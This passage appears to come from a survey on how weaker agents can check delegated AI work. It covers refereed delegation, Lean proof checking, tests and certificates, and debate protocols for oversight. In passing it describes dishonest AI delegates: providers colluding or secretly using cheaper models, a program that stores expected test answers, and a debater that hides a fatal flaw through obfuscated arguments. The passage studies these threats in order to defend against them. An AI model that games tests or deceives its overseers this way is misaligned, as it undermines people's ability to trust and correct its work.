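which is under 6%. At each level the referee compares all 20 fingerprints at once, because they are so short that sending them all is quicker than asking one question at a time.

With 100 checkpoints per level, the providers would repeat only about 1% of the training but would need more storage. Arun and colleagues estimate a few hundred gigabytes for 20 checkpoints of Llama-8B and a few terabytes for 100. These estimates cover only the weights. To resume training, a provider also needs the optimizer state, which is twice as large as the weights, so the total is about three times as high.

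A single training step of a large model is still too much work for a weak referee, so Verde looks within the step for the first operation on which the providers differ, such as a matrix multiplication. Each provider keeps a record of every operation, with fingerprints of its inputs and outputs. If the records list different operations, the referee checks the model's specification. If the inputs differ, it traces them back to the checkpoint or to an earlier operation on which both providers agreed. The referee has to run the operation itself only if the inputs match and the outputs differ. Doing so takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model, and the referee can split a large operation further.

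*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the source of the random checks on a model's trace described earlier, also includes a version in which a referee narrows a dispute between providers to one activation. The providers list all activations in a fixed order and attach to each one a fingerprint of everything before it. For 100 billion activations, the referee halves the disputed range 37 times and then recomputes a single value. If one provider is honest, this version exposes any false result, a stronger guarantee than the random checks give.

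### The cost of identical arithmetic

Refereed delegation requires honest providers to get exactly the same numbers, but rounding can make their results differ. If two honest providers used different chips, the referee would trace their disagreement to an operation they had rounded differently. It would then favour the provider whose rounding matched its own, and could punish the other for an honest result.

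Arun and colleagues wrote a library, RepOps, that performs additions in the same order on every chip. Each entry of a matrix product is a separate sum, so a processor can still compute many entries at once, but it must add the terms within each entry one after another, which leaves some of its capacity idle. The table shows how much longer RepOps took than standard software, and what two providers would therefore cost compared with one ordinary run.

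| Model and processor | Extra time, running | Extra time, training | Two providers, running | Two providers, training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1B, T4 (16 GB) | 218% | 374% | 6.4 times | 9.5 times |
| Llama-1B, A100 (40 GB) | 58% | 67% | 3.2 times | 3.3 times |
| Llama-8B, A100 (80 GB) | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning) | 4.0 times | 4.5 times |

These results support the paper's claim that the total overhead is less than tenfold. The introduction's claim that large matrix products take less than 30% longer is more doubtful, because the measured increases are about 35% on one processor and 60% to 70% on another. The tests used 32-bit numbers on a single processor. Developers commonly use 16-bit numbers to save memory and computation, and spread large models over many processors, which RepOps does not yet support. The overhead could be considerably higher when compared with the way companies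 run large models.

Arun and colleagues describe another approach, by Srivastava and colleagues, in which providers calculate at higher precision and record how they rounded the results. That made training GPT-2 only 20% to 40% slower, but it produced 18 MB of rounding records per step and can fail if an error spreads beyond the extra digits.

When Verde appeared, cryptographic proofs took at least 10,000 times as much computation as the job itself. Sable has since reduced this to between 41 and 50 times, so the advantage of using two providers has shrunk to roughly tenfold. The delegator could reduce the computation further by hiring the second provider for only a random 5% of jobs. A Llama-8B job would then take, on average, about 2.1 times as much computation as an ordinary run. Nearly all of the extra computation would come from the slower arithmetic, which the first provider has to use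 every time because it doesn't know which jobs the delegator will repeat.

### Choosing the better of two specialists

Refereed delegation checks whether a computation was executed correctly, so it can't help a delegator choose which model to use. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) uses two rival provers for that choice. In its motivating example, a researcher must choose between two models that predict how proteins interact. Running the models takes little compute, but finding out how the proteins actually interact can require a laboratory to make them, purify them and image them with an electron microscope. The researcher can question both provers, at least one of which is honest.

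For yes-or-no predictions, the researcher will, with high probability, choose a model whose error rate is at most 1 + ε times that of the better one. The researcher can set ε to any number above zero and needs at most one experiment. Suppose ε is 0.1. If the models are wrong in 1% and 1.2% of cases, the researcher will almost certainly choose the better one. If they are wrong in 1% and 1.05%, either choice satisfies the guarantee. For predictions that can be wrong by different amounts, the factor is 3 + ε. With only one prover, the researcher would need to know the truth in almost every case to get comparable precision.

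The method tests the models only where they disagree, because cases where both give the same answer don't help determine which is better. Suppose there are 1,048,576 cases, and one model is wrong in 10,000 of them and the other in 12,000. They share 8,000 of these errors, so they disagree in 6,000 cases, and the worse model is wrong in 4,000 of those. A random sample of 100 of all cases would contain less than one disagreement on average. In a random sample of 100 disagreements, the worse model would be wrong about 67 times and the better one about 33 times.

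A dishonest prover could offer the researcher a biased selection of disagreements, so the researcher needs a way to draw them fairly. This again uses halving:

1. One prover states the number of disagreements in total and in each half of the cases. If the total is false, at least one of the halves must be false too.
2. The other prover points to a false half, and the first one divides it again. After 20 rounds, one case is left, and the researcher checks it by running both models.
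3. Once the total of 6,000 is established, the researcher picks a random number up to 6,000, such as 4,127, and asks for the 4,127th disagreement in a fixed order.
4. The researcher uses the same halving to confirm that exactly 4,126 disagreements come before it.

Each prover then reports an answer for every case in the sample. If their reports conflict, the researcher runs an experiment on one of the conflicting cases and afterwards relies only on the prover that was right about it.

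But the provers still have to do the other experiments. The protocol's formula requires about 430 sampled cases to choose a model with at most twice the better one's error rate, with a 5% risk of failure. Reducing the margin to 10% raises this to about 21,000. A smaller sample may be enough in practice, but the method mostly moves the experimental work from the researcher to the provers.

The provers may also have to run both models on every possible input to find the disagreements. With 100 yes-or-no features, there are about 10³⁰ possible inputs. Canetti and colleagues prove that no general method with this guarantee can avoid such exponential work if 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can ever be true, is as hard as computer scientists believe.

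Any 3-SAT formula can be turned into two models. One answers yes when the formula and its first variable are both true, and the other answers yes when the formula is true and its first variable is false. One of the models is then secretly chosen at random to serve as the truth. If the formula can be true, the models differ and the method usually identifies the chosen one. Otherwise, both models always answer no, and the method can only guess. Repeating this several times therefore shows whether the formula can be true, so the method must take at least about as much work as solving 3-SAT.

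The work is manageable in special cases. If each model depends on only ten known features, for example, the provers need to try at most about a million combinations. The researcher can also accept a fixed additional error, such as a tenth of a percentage point, and draw ordinary random cases, so the provers don't have to search for every disagreement. Accepting this error is less useful when both models are very accurate, because it may be as large as the difference between them.

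### When both providers are wrong

All these guarantees require at least one provider to be honest. If both return the same false result, there is no dispute and the delegator accepts it. If they return different false results, the referee will expose at least one of them but may accept the other.

A deposit can make it risky for two providers to cheat together. In the earlier example, honest work on a task cost $1 and a cheaper model saved 90 cents. Suppose the winner of a dispute receives the loser's deposit. If both providers agree to cheat, each saves 90 cents, but either could secretly do the work properly and win the other's deposit. This betrayal is profitable if the deposit is more than 90 cents, whereas deterring cheating took a deposit of $90 when the delegator audited only 1% of tasks. But the deposit wouldn't deter cheating if one company owned both providers, because the money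 would only move between its own accounts.

Canetti and colleagues think that guarantees like theirs often still hold when both provers are self-interested, as long as the provers' interests conflict. They do not prove this, but they point to commercial systems that pay providers to expose each other.

Providers can also return the same wrong result without colluding. If both secretly run the same smaller model with reproducible arithmetic, their replies will be identical. They might also rent computers in the same data centre, which Arun and colleagues mention as a source of related faults, or resell answers from the same undisclosed source.

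Shared faults limit what extra providers can achieve. If a fault in software they all use spoils 1% of jobs, they will all be wrong on those jobs, however many providers the delegator hires. RepOps could introduce such a fault. Every provider and the referee would have to use compatible arithmetic, so a mistake in the library could give them all the same wrong number.

### Why the method doesn't fit reasoning in words

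As Canetti and colleagues note, known methods of refereed delegation are designed for fully specified, deterministic computations whose whole input the verifier can read. An argument in ordinary language has no fixed next step. Suppose two honest models investigate the shop's double charge, and one starts with the server logs while the other starts with the payment code. Their reports differ from the first sentence on, even though neither model has made a mistake, so the referee can't use the first difference to find an error.

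The referee could look for a direct contradiction instead. One model might write that two servers probably handled the same payment, and the other that the payment page probably sent it twice. The referee can't settle this by re-running one sentence. The right conclusion depends on the logs, the code and how payment systems usually fail, so the referee would need much of the knowledge it was using the models to supply.

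A delegator can still use refereed delegation to check the computation that produced a report. If two providers run the same model with the same prompt, random seed and arithmetic, any difference between their reports means that at least one didn't follow the instructions, and the referee can find out which. But if both providers follow the instructions and the model's output identifies the wrong server as the cause, they will return the same wrong report. In debate, two models argue opposite sides before a judge, so one may challenge such an error, but the judge then has to decide which argument is better.

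## Which answers can a weaker agent check for itself?

A delegator can check an answer without a judge when a short calculation shows whether it is right. Multiplying the two factors of 8051 was one such calculation. In other tasks, the delegate also has to send a certificate, extra information that makes the answer quick to check.

### Certificates

The simplest certificate is a counterexample. Suppose someone claims that *n*² + *n* + 41 is prime for every whole number *n* from 0 upwards. The claim holds for 0 to 39, but a delegate can disprove it by sending the number 40, because 40² + 40 + 41 = 1681, which is 41 × 41.

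A satisfying assignment is a set of choices that meets every condition on a list, which makes it a certificate that the conditions can all be met together. Suppose a shop wants to hire Ana or Ben, can't hire both Ben and Carl, and must hire Carl if it hires Ana. The assignment "Ana and Carl, not Ben" meets all three conditions, and the shop can confirm this by reading the list once. With 300 yes-or-no choices there are more than 10⁹⁰ combinations, but checking a proposed combination still takes only one reading of the list.

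Some certificates prove that a plan is the best possible. Suppose a delegator wants to make 3*x* + 2*y* as large as it can, where *x* + *y* is at most 4 and *x* is at most 2. The delegate proposes *x* = 2 and *y* = 2, which gives 10, and sends the multipliers 2 and 1 as a certificate. The delegator multiplies the first limit by 2 and the second by 1, then adds them:

(2*x* + 2*y*) + *x* ≤ 8 + 2, so 3*x* + 2*y* ≤ 10.

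So no plan can beat 10. This problem is a linear program, meaning that its goal and limits are all sums of quantities multiplied by fixed numbers. By the duality theorem, every linear program of any size that has a best plan also has multipliers that prove the plan is best.

The guarantee no longer holds when the quantities must be whole numbers. Suppose a workshop has four jobs, and no two can run at once. If 1 stands for a job that runs and 0 for one that doesn't, each of the six pairs adds up to at most 1. Adding the six limits and dividing by 3 proves that at most two jobs can run, but the true maximum is one. No multipliers can improve on this, because running half of every job would also satisfy the limits, and four halves add up to two. A solver can prove the true maximum by splitting the problem into cases, but a large problem may need an enormous number of them.

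Before a solver proves that its plan is the best, it can still prove a limit on how much better any other plan could be. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* gives the example of a tour of 24,978 places in Sweden, 855,597 units long, which Helsgaun found in March 2003. Proving it the shortest took another 14 months, but by June 2003 researchers had shown that every route was at least 855,528 units long. Helsgaun's tour was therefore at most 69 units too long, which is less than a hundredth of one percent. Such a limit would usually be enough for a delivery company, and the article recommends that systems report it along with their plan.

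Proving that something doesn't exist can take far more space than proving that it does. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek studied whether one can colour the whole numbers from 1 to *N* red or blue so that no three numbers with *a*² + *b*² = *c*² all have the same colour. Such a colouring exists for *N* = 7,824 and fits in less than a kilobyte. There is none for *N* = 7,825, and their proof of this took up 200 terabytes.

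No known type of certificate is always short when it proves that a set of conditions can't be met or that a tour is the shortest possible, and most computer scientists doubt that such a type exists. Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) describes the related P versus NP problem as the question of whether everything that is efficient to verify is also efficient to compute. If it were, agents would have much less reason to delegate problems whose answers they can check.

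When an answer has no certificate, a weaker agent can still check it by questioning the prover, at least in theory. For example, a prover can use the sumcheck protocol to show that a formula has no satisfying assignments. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) cites Adi Shamir's result that an efficient verifier can check any problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it took an impractical amount of time. But the standard honest prover has to add up every case, and with 300 yes-or-no choices there are too many for it to ever finish.

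### What a proof assistant checks

A claim about infinitely many cases needs a proof. A weaker agent may be unable to follow the proof, but a program called a proof assistant can check it mechanically. In Lean, the most widely used proof assistant for AI-written mathematics, a small part called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules of logic, a few axioms and facts already proved. An AI model can search for the steps by any method, since a mistake in the search leads at worst to a proof that the kernel rejects.

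Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* explains that human mathematicians leave out obvious steps, but Lean needs all of them. This used to make formal proofs too laborious for most purposes. In September 2026, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow noted on the blog Computational Complexity that people can now have AI write Lean code just as they have it write Python. Claude agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved in the 1990s, in 11 days. According to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*, the formal proof has 13 million lines.

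The delegator still has to run the check properly. A Lean proof can contain gaps marked "sorry" or added axioms, and either could make a false theorem appear proved. A bug in the kernel, the part of Lean that checks proofs, could do the same. Lean's Comparator tool can therefore check a submitted proof with nanoda, a separately written kernel, as well as with Lean's own.

OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts in October 2026 and withdrew three of them a day later over a sign error, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The error invalidated a central argument in one manuscript, and the other two built on it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI*, adds that all three came from a group that had no Lean proofs. If the argument had been written in Lean, Lean's proof checker would have rejected the faulty step.

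### The proofs of VP ≠ VNP

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published an AI-written proof of a conjecture Leslie Valiant made in 1979. The conjecture concerns two formulas for a square table of numbers. For a table with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a 13 × 13 table, each formula has more than six billion terms. A shortcut called Gaussian elimination finds the determinant with fewer than a thousand multiplications and divisions. Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut.

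VP contains the formulas that take fairly few additions and multiplications to compute, and VNP is a broader class that includes the permanent. The proofs show that the number of operations needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size, so the two classes differ. NDTV explains that VP versus VNP is the algebraic counterpart of P versus NP, which the proofs don't settle. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far off.

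Researchers had failed to find a proof for 47 years. Anthropic's paper is about 70 pages long, and kv.by's *ИИ Claude заявил о решении очередной математической задачи* puts the formal version at about 73,000 lines of Lean. Root.cz reports that three independently written checkers accepted the formal proof. No human mathematician had checked the argument when Anthropic published it, but anyone with a suitable computer could run the checkers without understanding the proof.

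The delegate writes the formal version, which can take little time compared with the search. OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to find its September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. Formalisation and verification together took another 17 hours, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

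To rely on the VP ≠ VNP result, a delegator has to read the formal statement and the definitions it uses, including those of a circuit, the permanent and the two classes. If the definition of a circuit mistakenly left out subtraction and negative numbers, the theorem would still be true and Lean would accept its proof, but it would be a much weaker result, which Mark Jerrum and Marc Snir published in 1982. Anthropic warns in its documentation that Lean doesn't establish that the formal statements match the paper.

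### Checking the statement

The same problem can arise in ordinary software. Suppose the shop asks for a proof that its program never refunds more than the customer paid. The delegate writes this in Lean as "payment − refund ≥ 0" and represents dollar amounts as natural numbers (whole numbers from 0 up). When Lean subtracts natural numbers, the result is never below 0, so 300 − 500 is 0. The statement is therefore true of every program, including one that refunds $500 on a $300 payment, and the kernel will accept the proof.

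The shop could test the statement by substituting a program it knows to be wrong. If the statement can still be proved, it is too weak. But passing this test doesn't show that the statement covers everything the shop cares about, so someone who knows what the shop wants still has to read the statement.

Several of OpenAI's formal proofs cover slightly less than the papers they accompany. One paper proves that any method of multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices needs at least about *n*^2.25 ÷ 2 multiplications or divisions. According to *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), the Lean proof covers only methods that don't divide. The full result needs a further argument that division doesn't help.

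Another paper disproves the exponential time hypothesis, which proposed a limit on how fast any algorithm could find satisfying assignments. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that the Lean version of the proof establishes a slightly slower running time than the paper does. That running time is still fast enough to disprove the hypothesis.

A formal proof can also establish the right theorem without showing that the written argument for it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof wrongly factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 at *x* = 0, where the original expression equals 1. When asked to turn this argument into Lean, the model produced a valid proof that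 used the correct factorisation, (*x* + 1)(*x* − 1)², instead of the faulty one.

They found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One lemma in the paper limits the size of a function using four extra derivatives (rates of change, rates of change of those, and so on). The closest Lean version needs five, so it proves less. Hansen still thinks the Lean code solves the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. A delegator that wants only the final theorem can ignore the difference, but one that plans to reuse the paper's lemma can't assume that Lean has checked it.

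Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer program can faithfully translate every mathematical text, because resolving the ambiguities is harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will ever stop. Their result covers all texts, including deliberately difficult ones, so it doesn't prevent a person from confirming one short statement.

How hard it is to confirm that a formal statement means what was intended depends mainly on how many definitions it uses. Fermat's Last Theorem needs only whole numbers, addition and powers. According to Anthropic's report on the project, people wrote the one-line statement of the theorem, and Claude agents wrote all the other Lean code. Nobody had to confirm that the intermediate statements matched a textbook, because a true but irrelevant lemma can't make the final theorem false.

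People may have to read more of a project when it has more definitions. In an online discussion of another AI formalisation, Auguste Poiroux said that the team had checked the critical Lean statements by hand (Topaz, Litt and Poiroux, 2025). The Lean Eval benchmark avoids this by having people write each statement first. A model can supply only the proof, and a problem counts as solved only if Comparator accepts the submission, according to Lean's documentation.

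### Tests as partial certificates

Most delegated programs come with tests instead of proofs. If a test is correct, failing it proves that the program is wrong, but passing a test shows only that the program works in one case.

Suppose the shop asks for a program that finds orders it has charged more than once. The delegate's program goes through the list of charges and reports an order whenever the charge just before it was for the same order. The shop tries three lists of order numbers:

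| Charges | Correct result | Program's result |
|---|---|---|
| 7, 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 7, 8 | None | None |
| 7, 8, 8 | 8 | 8 |

The program passes all three tests, but it reports nothing for the list 7, 8, 7. In a busy shop, other customers' charges would usually come between the two charges for one order, so the program would miss most of the double charges it was meant to find.

A delegator can calculate how strongly random tests support a program's correctness. If a program is wrong on a share *e* of real cases, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests drawn from those cases is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. A program that is wrong 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 300 tests. One that is wrong in one case in a million has about a 99.97% chance of passing them. That error rate might be acceptable for product recommendations but not for a payment system that handles millions of charges. The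 calculation also assumes that the delegate can't see the tests in advance. If it can, it could write a program that stores the expected answers.

For some tasks, the delegator can check every result instead of testing the program beforehand. If it wants a list of names sorted alphabetically, for example, it can confirm that the names are in order and that none were added or removed. The program may still contain errors, but the delegator will catch any wrong result before using it.

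### Models trained to prove their answers

Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum applied this idea to trained models in 2024. Their self-proving model gives an answer and then has to prove to a fixed verifier, a hand-written program, that the answer is right. The verifier's soundness holds for every input and every model, so no model can get a wrong answer accepted. The model's ability to prove its right answers holds only on average over typical inputs.

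Their experiment used the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two others. For 1,001 and 357 it is 7. As its proof, the model sends two multipliers, here 5 and −14, and the verifier checks that 7 divides both numbers and that

5 × 1,001 − 14 × 357 = 7.

Any number that divides both 1,001 and 357 must also divide the left side, so it must divide 7 and can't be larger. If the model answered 14, the first check would fail, since 14 doesn't divide 357. If it answered 1, no multipliers could pass the second check, because the left side is always a multiple of 7.

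A small language model trained in the usual way gave the right divisor for almost every pair of numbers up to 10,000, but it couldn't prove its answers. After training on examples of accepted proofs, it proved about 60% of them. Further training, which rewarded the model whenever the verifier accepted its proof, raised this to about 78%. Adding the intermediate steps of the calculation to the examples worked best, and the model then proved about 96% of its answers.

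A delegator using the last model would have to handle the remaining 4% of cases another way, most likely by escalating them. Many of those answers would be correct, but the verifier can't distinguish them from the wrong ones. The experiment also doesn't show that self-proving models save work, because a standard method finds the greatest common divisor almost as quickly as the verifier checks it. The savings would have to come from tasks where answers are hard to find but someone has already designed an efficient proof. Hammond and Adam-Day try to remove the need for a proof designed in advance by training the verifier as well, though a learned verifier may accept wrong answers.

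### Splitting a task into checkable parts

Many tasks have no certificate as a whole, so Tomašev and colleagues advise delegators to split a task until each part can be checked. They call delegation "trustless" when the delegator can check the outcome mechanically, as with a mathematical proof, and splitting could extend this to larger tasks. The shop can't easily check a report that it owes customers $4,310 for double charges, but it can check a list of the affected orders, the amount of each charge and the sum.

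In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) work out when many small checks are better than one large one for a person with limited time and attention. Small checks are easier to carry out correctly, but each one is another chance to reject a correct answer. If a person rejects 2% of correct parts, a correct answer with 20 parts would pass all the checks only 67% of the time. In their example of checking a matrix product, five small random checks meet the required error limits, but a full multiplication with the same effort doesn't. That result depends on their assumptions about how demanding each check is for a person.

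Even if every part is right, the whole can be wrong because the split was wrong. The shop's list might contain every double charge by card but leave out those made through a payment app, because nobody created a part for them. The total would then be too low even though each part passed its check.

The parts can also affect one another. Suppose an agent has to buy two items as cheaply as possible and gives each purchase to a different delegate. Each delegate finds the lowest price for its item, $10 plus $4 for delivery, and proves it by listing every offer. The total is $28. But another seller offers both items at $11 each with a single $4 delivery charge, for a total of $26. Both delegates answered correctly, but the orchestrator wrongly assumed that the cheapest way to buy each item separately would also be the cheapest way to buy both.

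Splitting a task therefore adds another claim to check, that the whole is correct if the parts are. In a formal proof, the kernel checks this claim too, because the final theorem has to follow from the lemmas. Claude's version of Fermat's Last Theorem contains 30,300 proved theorems, but the proof uses only 29,500 of them, so a part can be correct without helping to prove the result. In most other work, nobody has written down exactly how the parts support the conclusion, so the delegator has to judge whether they do.

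Arguments in ordinary language are especially hard to split into steps that can be checked separately. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc describe 2020 experiments by Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges flagged some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable. A step may look reasonable alone but use a word in a different sense from an earlier step, or depend on an assumption that another step contradicts.

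Advice on settling a lawsuit is hard to check for the same reason. A delegator can check the dates, the quotations from the contract and the arithmetic of the damages. But whether to accept the offer also depends on how strong the whole case is and how much risk the client is willing to take, and checking individual facts isn't enough to judge either.

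## How can reasoning that rests on human judgement be checked?

Suppose a company has a model draft a supply contract of 1,000 clauses. The contract is sound only if a competent lawyer would accept every clause, and a small slip can be expensive. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) cites misplaced commas that cost companies and governments millions of dollars. The company could pay a lawyer to read the whole contract, but it would rather ask about a few clauses and still be able to rely on the rest.

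### Why ordinary interactive proofs fail

In the theory of computation, an oracle is a source of answers that a program can query but can't look inside. Here the lawyer is the oracle. A program that reviews the contract would send the lawyer a question about each clause and combine the answers. The web or a private database can also be an oracle.

A protocol like sumcheck needs to compute a function at points the original sum doesn't use. In the earlier example, the sum used the function *g* only at 0 and 1, but the verifier caught the false claim by computing *g* at 5 and 3, which it could do because *g* has a formula. A lawyer can accept or reject clause 12, but no formula extends the lawyer's verdicts to points that don't correspond to any clause.

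Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras point out that the main theorems about interactive proofs are false once a computation can consult an arbitrary oracle. A result relativizes if it still holds with any oracle. According to *How to Avoid Debate*, the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute considers this property essential for any interactive proof used in AI safety.

### Debate between two models

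*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed adding a second model that argues against the first. Both models see the question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which model gave the most true and useful information, and that model wins while the other loses.

Suppose the drafter says the contract is safe to sign, and a critic disagrees. The critic says clause 412 lets the supplier raise its prices at will. The drafter replies that clause 30 caps every increase at 3% a year, and the critic points out that clause 30 expires after the first year. If the drafter has no answer, it concedes, and the judge has had to read only two clauses. The judge shouldn't end the debate as soon as the answer seems clear, because the contract seemed unsafe after the first objection and safe after the reply.

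A debate follows one line of argument through a huge tree of possible objections and replies. One line can be enough if both debaters choose their strongest arguments. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. A novice can't tell whether a champion's move is good, but can count the score at the end of a game between two champions.

In theory, more rounds let the same judge settle harder questions. With one statement from the drafter, the judge can settle questions whose answers have a short proof it can check. With a reply from the critic, the judge can settle whether the drafter has a claim that survives every objection. If the number of rounds can grow with the length of the question, perfect debaters can settle any problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Interactive proofs with one prover can do this too, but of the two, only debate still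 works when the computation relies on an oracle, such as the lawyer's judgement. In a debate, the judge only has to ask the lawyer about the last disputed point.

In practice, debate depends on it being harder to lie than to refute a lie, which Irving and colleagues call their central claim. They acknowledge that researchers have to test this claim in each setting. The claim can't hold if the decisive fact stays hidden. For example, two models can't usefully debate how a coin landed if nobody shows the coin, and they can't settle whether a supplier secretly plans to break a contract.

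Irving and colleagues proposed debate mainly as a way to train models, with the judge's verdicts as the reward. After training, the drafter could answer without a debate. A company that doesn't trust the training could still hold a debate about its own contract.

### One question for the lawyer

The 2018 theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. A real model might know that its opponent is wrong but be unable to do the work needed to show it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore designed protocols in which the honest debater never has to do much more work than a proper review would take, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. They call this doubly-efficient debate, because the debaters' work stays manageable and the judge's work is far smaller still. If the lawyer would always give the same answer to the same question, the simplest protocol has three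 steps:

1. The drafter writes out a complete record of the review, with every question for the lawyer, the answer it expects and every step from those answers to the conclusion.
2. The critic names one step that it considers wrong, such as the expected answer on clause 412, and lists the parts of the record that this step depends on.
3. The judge reads only those parts and checks the step, asking the lawyer if necessary. If the step is right, the drafter wins. Otherwise the critic wins.

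If the contract is sound, the drafter can write a true record and win no matter which step the critic names. If the contract isn't sound, a record that concludes "sound" must contain at least one wrong step, because correct steps would have led to the opposite conclusion. An honest critic can find the wrong step by doing the review itself.

In this protocol, for a review of *T* steps in which the longest question has length *l*, the debaters' work is proportional to *T* log *T* and the judge's to *l* log *T*. The lawyer answers at most one question, whether the contract has 1,000 clauses or a million. Another version finds the disputed step by repeated halving, as in refereed delegation, but the judge has to read more.

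Real lawyers disagree, so a further version has the drafter state how likely a lawyer is to accept each clause. If the drafter gives clause 412 a 75% chance and the critic objects, the judge polls lawyers about that clause. The drafter wins if the share who accept it is close enough to 75%.

The number of verdicts in this poll is proportional to *K*², where *K* measures how much small shifts in the lawyers' answers can change the conclusion. If a contract needs all 1,000 clauses, *K* can be about 1,000, because 1,000 small risks add up. *K*² is then a million, so asking about every clause would take fewer verdicts. Even when *K* is 1, the protocol's formula requires about 20 million verdicts on the disputed clause. The theorem shows only that this number doesn't grow with the length of the contract if *K* stays fixed.

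All these protocols require the drafter to write out its full reasoning in steps that a patient human could check, which may be impossible. If any three clauses can combine to create a loophole, a complete review of 1,000 clauses must cover about 166 million combinations. A model might recognise a sound contract from experience without examining them all. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* notes that a version of a computation that humans can check may be far too long for a model to produce, even when a version that another AI could check is short.

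### Flaws that neither debater can find

Recursive debate removes the need to write out the whole record. The drafter splits its claim into a few parts, the critic chooses one to challenge, and the drafter splits that part in turn. If the drafter divides 1,000 clauses into ten groups and keeps dividing the chosen group into ten, the critic's third choice leaves a single clause for the lawyer to judge.

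In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

For example, let *N* be the product of two secret 300-digit primes. The Miller–Rabin test quickly shows that *N* isn't prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors. A dishonest debater claims that *N* is prime, splits the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that each contains no factor. Both debaters can run the test, so both know that at least one of these claims is false. But the critic can't tell which range to challenge without factoring *N*, and no publicly known method can do that in a practical amount of time.

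The critic could convince a mathematician by showing the result of the Miller–Rabin test, but the recursive protocol only lets it choose a range. Many other questions have no such test. From experience with similar contracts, a critic might be confident that this one has a loophole without knowing which of the 166 million combinations causes it. If only one clause is wrong and the critic guesses among ten groups three times, it will find that clause in one debate in 1,000, so a dishonest drafter would win almost every time.

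### Estimating where the flaw might be

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the critic an easier job. It becomes an estimator, which states how likely each part is to be right but doesn't have to find the flaw. The drafter, now the prover, chooses which part to examine:

1. The prover claims that the contract is sound, and the estimator gives a probability that this is true.
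2. The prover splits the contract into ten groups of clauses. The estimator gives probabilities for the groups, including how errors in different groups are related.
3. The prover picks one group and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this with smaller and smaller groups, until the lawyer judges the last claim.

The prover earns an initial reward that is larger on average if the estimator considers its answer likely. It then gains reward when it correctly says whether an estimate is too high or too low, and loses reward when it is mistaken, in proportion to the size of the estimate's error. The protocol measures each error against the estimates at the next level down, and the last one against the lawyer's verdict.

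Suppose one of the ten groups contains a loophole, but neither model knows which. The estimator can assign the contract a 0% chance of being sound and each group a 90% chance, since exactly one group is at fault. The prover then gets no initial reward for claiming that the contract is sound. If it challenges the 90% for a random group as too low, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once in ten, so it gains nothing on average from the false claim, even though the estimator hasn't found the loophole.

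But a dishonest estimator could give the same figures for a sound contract. The estimate for the whole contract would then be wrong by 100 percentage points, but the honest prover would gain only 0.1 for correctly saying that 90% is too low. The estimator could reduce the error to 1 point for each smaller group and to 0.1 points for each clause. The protocol raises the stakes at every level to compensate, but that works only if small errors about the parts can't hide a large error about the whole.

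Brown-Cohen and colleagues express this as ρ-stability. A way of splitting a claim into parts is ρ-stable if, whenever each part has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. If a contract needs all ten groups to be right, ρ is 10, because ten 1% risks can add up to a 10% risk.

Conclusions that rest on plenty of evidence are more stable. Suppose the drafter says that a court would enforce clause 412 because most rulings on similar clauses, 60 out of 90, upheld them. The drafter would have to be wrong about at least 15 of those 60 for the majority to disappear. If there were a 1% chance of being wrong about each, the majority would disappear at most 4% of the time, so ρ is 60 ÷ 15, or 4.

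The main theorem sets two bounds on the prover's average reward. First, a prover that knows the answers to all the parts of a claim and has a stable way to split it can earn at least a certain minimum by being honest, whatever the estimator does. Second, for any prover, there is an estimator that limits the reward to that minimum multiplied by the share of questions the prover answers correctly, plus a small margin. A true argument may therefore fail if it is unstable, but the protocol still doesn't reward false answers.

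With *d* levels, useful feedback for training takes roughly ρ^*d* debates. For the contract split into tens, that is 10³ = 1,000 debates, which is no better than guessing at clauses. The method saves work only when ρ is well below the number of parts.

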